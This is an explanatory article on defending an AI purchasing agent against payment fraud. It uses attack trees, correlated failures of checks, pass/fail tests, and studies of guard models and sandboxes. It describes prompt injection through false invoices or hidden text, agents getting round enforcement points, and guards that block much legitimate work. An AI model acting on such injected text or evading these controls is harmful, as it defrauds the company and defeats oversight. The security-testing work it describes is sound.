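An attack tree starts with a harmful outcome and divides it into the ways an attacker could cause it. In *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to agents, the outcome is at the root, and the levels below it are the attacker's objectives, techniques and specific points of entry. The attacker needs to meet only one of the conditions under an OR branch, but all of those under an AND branch. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) also uses a sequential AND for steps that must happen in order, and attaches each defence to the step it makes harder.

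AEGIS lists formal attack trees as future work. For the purchasing company, a simple one might look like this.

- Goal: the company's money reaches a fraudster's account (AND)
  - The bank is willing to pay that account
  - Something triggers the payment (OR)
    - Somebody pays outside the control plane (AND)
      - They have a working bank login
      - The bank accepts payments that did not pass the enforcement point
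    - The control plane allows the payment (AND)
      - A false invoice, hidden text or a dishonest user leads the agent to request it
      - The supplier's record contains the fraudster's account
      - The payment needs no approval, or the finance manager approves it (OR)
    - The payment goes through during an outage (AND)
      - The policy engine is unavailable
      - The system fails open
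      - The agent requests the payment before the engine recovers
    - A compromised component releases the payment (AND)
      - The attacker controls the component
      - The component can use the bank login

The company can close an AND branch by preventing any one of its conditions, but it has to prevent every alternative to close an OR branch. Changing the old password may stop somebody from paying outside the control plane, but it leaves the other three routes open.

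All four routes work only if the bank will pay the fraudster. If the bank pays only accounts on an approved list, the attacker has to get an account onto that list, whichever route they take. The list therefore protects against more of the attack tree than any other control.

The bank's list also has to be independent of the other controls. Suppose the company copies the list automatically from its supplier records. One false change to a record would then add the fraudster's account to the bank's list and let the payment pass the policy engine's comparison. It could also remove the warning about an unfamiliar account from the finance manager's screen. Someone who has phoned the supplier should therefore add new accounts to the bank's list separately.

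The agent might also change the supplier's record itself. In Tallam's example of a bank's agent, a rule stops the agent from reading an account and then changing a payee in the same session. Every transfer also needs approval before it goes through, because nobody can silently reverse a completed payment.

This tree covers only payments to a fraudster's account. A genuine supplier that bills for paper it never delivers is already on the approved list, so that fraud needs a separate tree.

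### When several checks fail together

Suppose a fraudulent payment has to pass three checks, each of which misses 10% of such payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule of multiplying the miss rates, so the probability that all three checks miss the payment is 0.1³, or 0.1%. This rule works only if the checks fail independently.

Now suppose a shared fault, such as a false supplier record, defeats all three checks 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, they still fail independently. The joint miss rate is

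0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%.

Out of 1,000 fraudulent payments, about 51 get through instead of one. Adding a fourth, otherwise independent check with the same shared fault would reduce this only to about 50. Halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce it to about 26, so the company should first find out what its checks have in common.

AEGIS considers it unlikely that all its defences will fail at once, partly because it assumes they are independent. But in its table of defences, audit logging is the means of detection for six of 13 attack vectors, including tampering with the audit log, so if logging fails, the company may miss attacks through all six.

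Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same dangerous actions. The checks were a set of fixed text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges, and the test included 560 actions they should have blocked.

| Checks | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
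| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Models from different vendors also tended to miss the same actions. Combining rules with a model worked better, although Yang could not establish that the two failed independently. The test cases came from the project that developed the rules, and no attacker adapted to them.

A check's accuracy may not show how much it adds to the existing checks. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three language models together had missed. The purchasing company should therefore test a new check on the bad payments that its existing checks miss.

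Two policy engines may also share faults if AI systems wrote both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which programs by different models failed on the same tests much more often than independent programs would. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if they had failed independently.

### Seven pass-or-fail tests

A company can turn each threat into a test with a clear result. The first five threats in the table come from AEGIS's minimum test suite, applied here to the purchasing company. Loss of the policy engine and a failed stop order are also worth testing.

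| Threat | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Attempt a payment that avoids the enforcement point | The bank refuses it |
| Altered policy | Offer the engine an unsigned policy, then an outdated one with a valid signature | The engine rejects both |
| Reused credentials | Submit an expired token and an approval that somebody has already used | The control plane rejects both |
| Altered records | In a copy of the log, edit one record, delete one from the middle and delete the last one | The integrity check detects all three changes |
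| Coordinated actions | Have three agents each propose $4,000 on the same $12,000 invoice | The control plane raises an alert and holds the payment that would exceed the limit |
| Loss of the policy engine | Stop the engine while a payment is waiting, then restart it without a policy | No payment goes out until the engine has a valid policy |
| Failed stop order | Block the usual route for stop orders, then stop an agent during a task | Within a set time, the bank refuses the agent's credential and its helpers stop too |

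The company should run these tests in a copy of the system connected to a test account at the bank. To test for the loss of the engine, it can use software that deliberately causes failures. Microsoft's toolkit includes such a feature, according to *AgentKernel* (2026), a paper on a competing design.

A defence can pass a test and still miss a harmful retrieval if the test uses too much data. One of AEGIS's sample rules raises an alert when agents retrieve more than 100 gigabytes in 12 hours. The rule would pass a test with 200 gigabytes, but the purchasing company's entire supplier list is probably far smaller than the threshold. The test should therefore use the smallest amount of data whose retrieval would do serious harm.

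Each test also needs a matching legitimate action that should succeed. A control plane that blocks everything would pass the first test, so the company should check that an ordinary payment still goes through. It should look for that payment on the test account's statement as well as in the control plane's log.

AEGIS recommends testing controls every quarter. The company should also repeat the tests after every update, since one changed default could make a fail-closed system fail open.

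*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that even if a defence wrongly blocks no actions in 10,000 trials, its true rate of wrongful blocks could be as high as 0.038%. At that rate, the purchasing company would have about 38 wrongly blocked actions a day. The calculation assumes that the company's actions resemble those in the test.

Fixed tests cover only the attacks somebody has thought of. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine that keeps a history of agents' actions, therefore also gives a language model the policy and a forbidden goal, and has it search for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal and that the policy would allow. The purchasing company could do the same with a copy of its rules. A search that finds nothing shows only that one model failed to find a gap.

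### What Tallam's internal tests measure

Tallam tested the core of a policy engine for the five-plane architecture. In the first test, the engine calculated the permissions shared along 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains of up to six steps. Every answer matched the formal rule. The engine also rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission that the delegating agent did not have.

In the second test, with 20,000 repetitions, the mean decision time was about 5 to 15 microseconds, and 99% of decisions took less than 20. Four-step chains were faster than one-step chains, so chain length alone does not explain the differences.

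These results show that the software follows Tallam's rule and that the calculation is fast. They do not measure the security of a live system, because only the engine was real. Even if the engine calculated the shared permissions perfectly, a live purchasing agent might have a route around it, or an administrator might have given the agent the wrong permissions.

Tallam acknowledges that a full-system evaluation is still needed. The proposed measures include the share of attacks stopped, the share of legitimate actions wrongly blocked and the share of actions sent to a person. Another is the share of the seven possible intervention points at which the control plane can act. A system that can act only immediately before a tool call takes effect scores one out of seven.

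### Tests of attacks and ordinary work

A useful test of a whole system must measure attack success, false blocks and task completion together. Several 2026 studies report attack success and task completion. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks tool calls against formally verified rules. *CT0* (2026) uses a cybersecurity model as a guard, and *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses a small general-purpose model. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested combinations of controls on a coding agent, including a strict sandbox.

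| Control | Successful attacks, before and after | Legitimate tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *LEANGUARD*, against direct prompt injection | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| *CT0*, first guard | 16 → 4 of 64 | 23 → 13 of 32 |
| *CT0*, second guard | 16 → 2 of 64 | 23 → 22 of 32 |
| *What Can Be Enforced?*, strictest gate | 45 → 4 of 949 | 26.4% → 16.3% in one group of office tasks |
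| Singh and Srinivasa, strict sandbox | None observed with the sandbox | 6 of 8 and 12 of 24 in two sets of runs with the sandbox |

Most of these controls stopped many attacks but also prevented a lot of ordinary work. The strictest gate in *What Can Be Enforced?* intervened in 78% of tool calls, which would be 78,000 a day at the purchasing company. It reduced completion in one group of office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the gate.

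The loss is not inevitable, since CT0's second guard stopped more attacks than the first and reduced the number of completed tasks by only one. LEANGUARD's effect on task completion depended on the work because, as deployed, it generally let agents read data but not change it. In telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Similar restrictions would suit an agent that only reads invoices, but would stop the purchasing agent from paying them.

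*Permission Denied* (2026) measured how strict security rules affect coding agents' ordinary work, but not how many attacks the rules would stop. On 82 tasks that remained solvable under the rules, the agents' success rates fell by a modest 2.4 to 13.5 percentage points.

False-block rates can depend heavily on test conditions. Yang found 6 wrongly blocked actions out of 379 in one set of results and 76 in another, although its records listed the same model version for both. Counting requests for human review as successful catches instead of misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The purchasing company should count these requests separately, because they help only if somebody has time to review them properly.

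Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Singh and Srinivasa judged this by the files and messages that reached their destination, because a log may show a blocked action even though the data arrived by another route. When they added a service to deliver approved requests from the sandbox, legitimate uploads worked again, but secrets got out too. The service checked where each message was going but did not properly check its contents.

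Benchmark scores can also overstate what an attacker achieved. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests of FORGE, the benchmark counted 69 of 4,745 attacked runs under one policy as successful attacks. In 23 of these, it counted attempted tool calls that never achieved the attacker's goal. The other 46 were harmful recommendations in the agent's final answer, which FORGE does not check.

### Independent tests

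Testing by someone other than the developer is less common. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode, its model-based check for Claude Code, with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded with its three newest models. Because the attempts repeated the same 72 scenarios, they provide less evidence than 720 different attacks would, and the true success rate for similar scenarios could still be about 4%. Within weeks, an outside researcher reported an attack that usually succeeded, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

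Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Measuring the Permission Gate* as the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They tested an earlier version on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. Such tasks help find weaknesses, but their error rates are not comparable with those Anthropic reported from real use.

A success rate for single attempts would understate the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly, for example by sending the purchasing agent an invoice every day. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the previous model.

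None of these outside tests measures attack success, false blocks and task completion together for a company's control plane in ordinary use. The purchasing company could measure all three by running last month's genuine invoices and a set of attacks through a test system. It should keep some of the attacks secret from whoever writes the rules. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports 96.7% accuracy for the rules Yang later tested, but its developers had used failures on the same cases to improve the rules. When Yang tested the rules on new cases from areas they were not designed for, they missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked.
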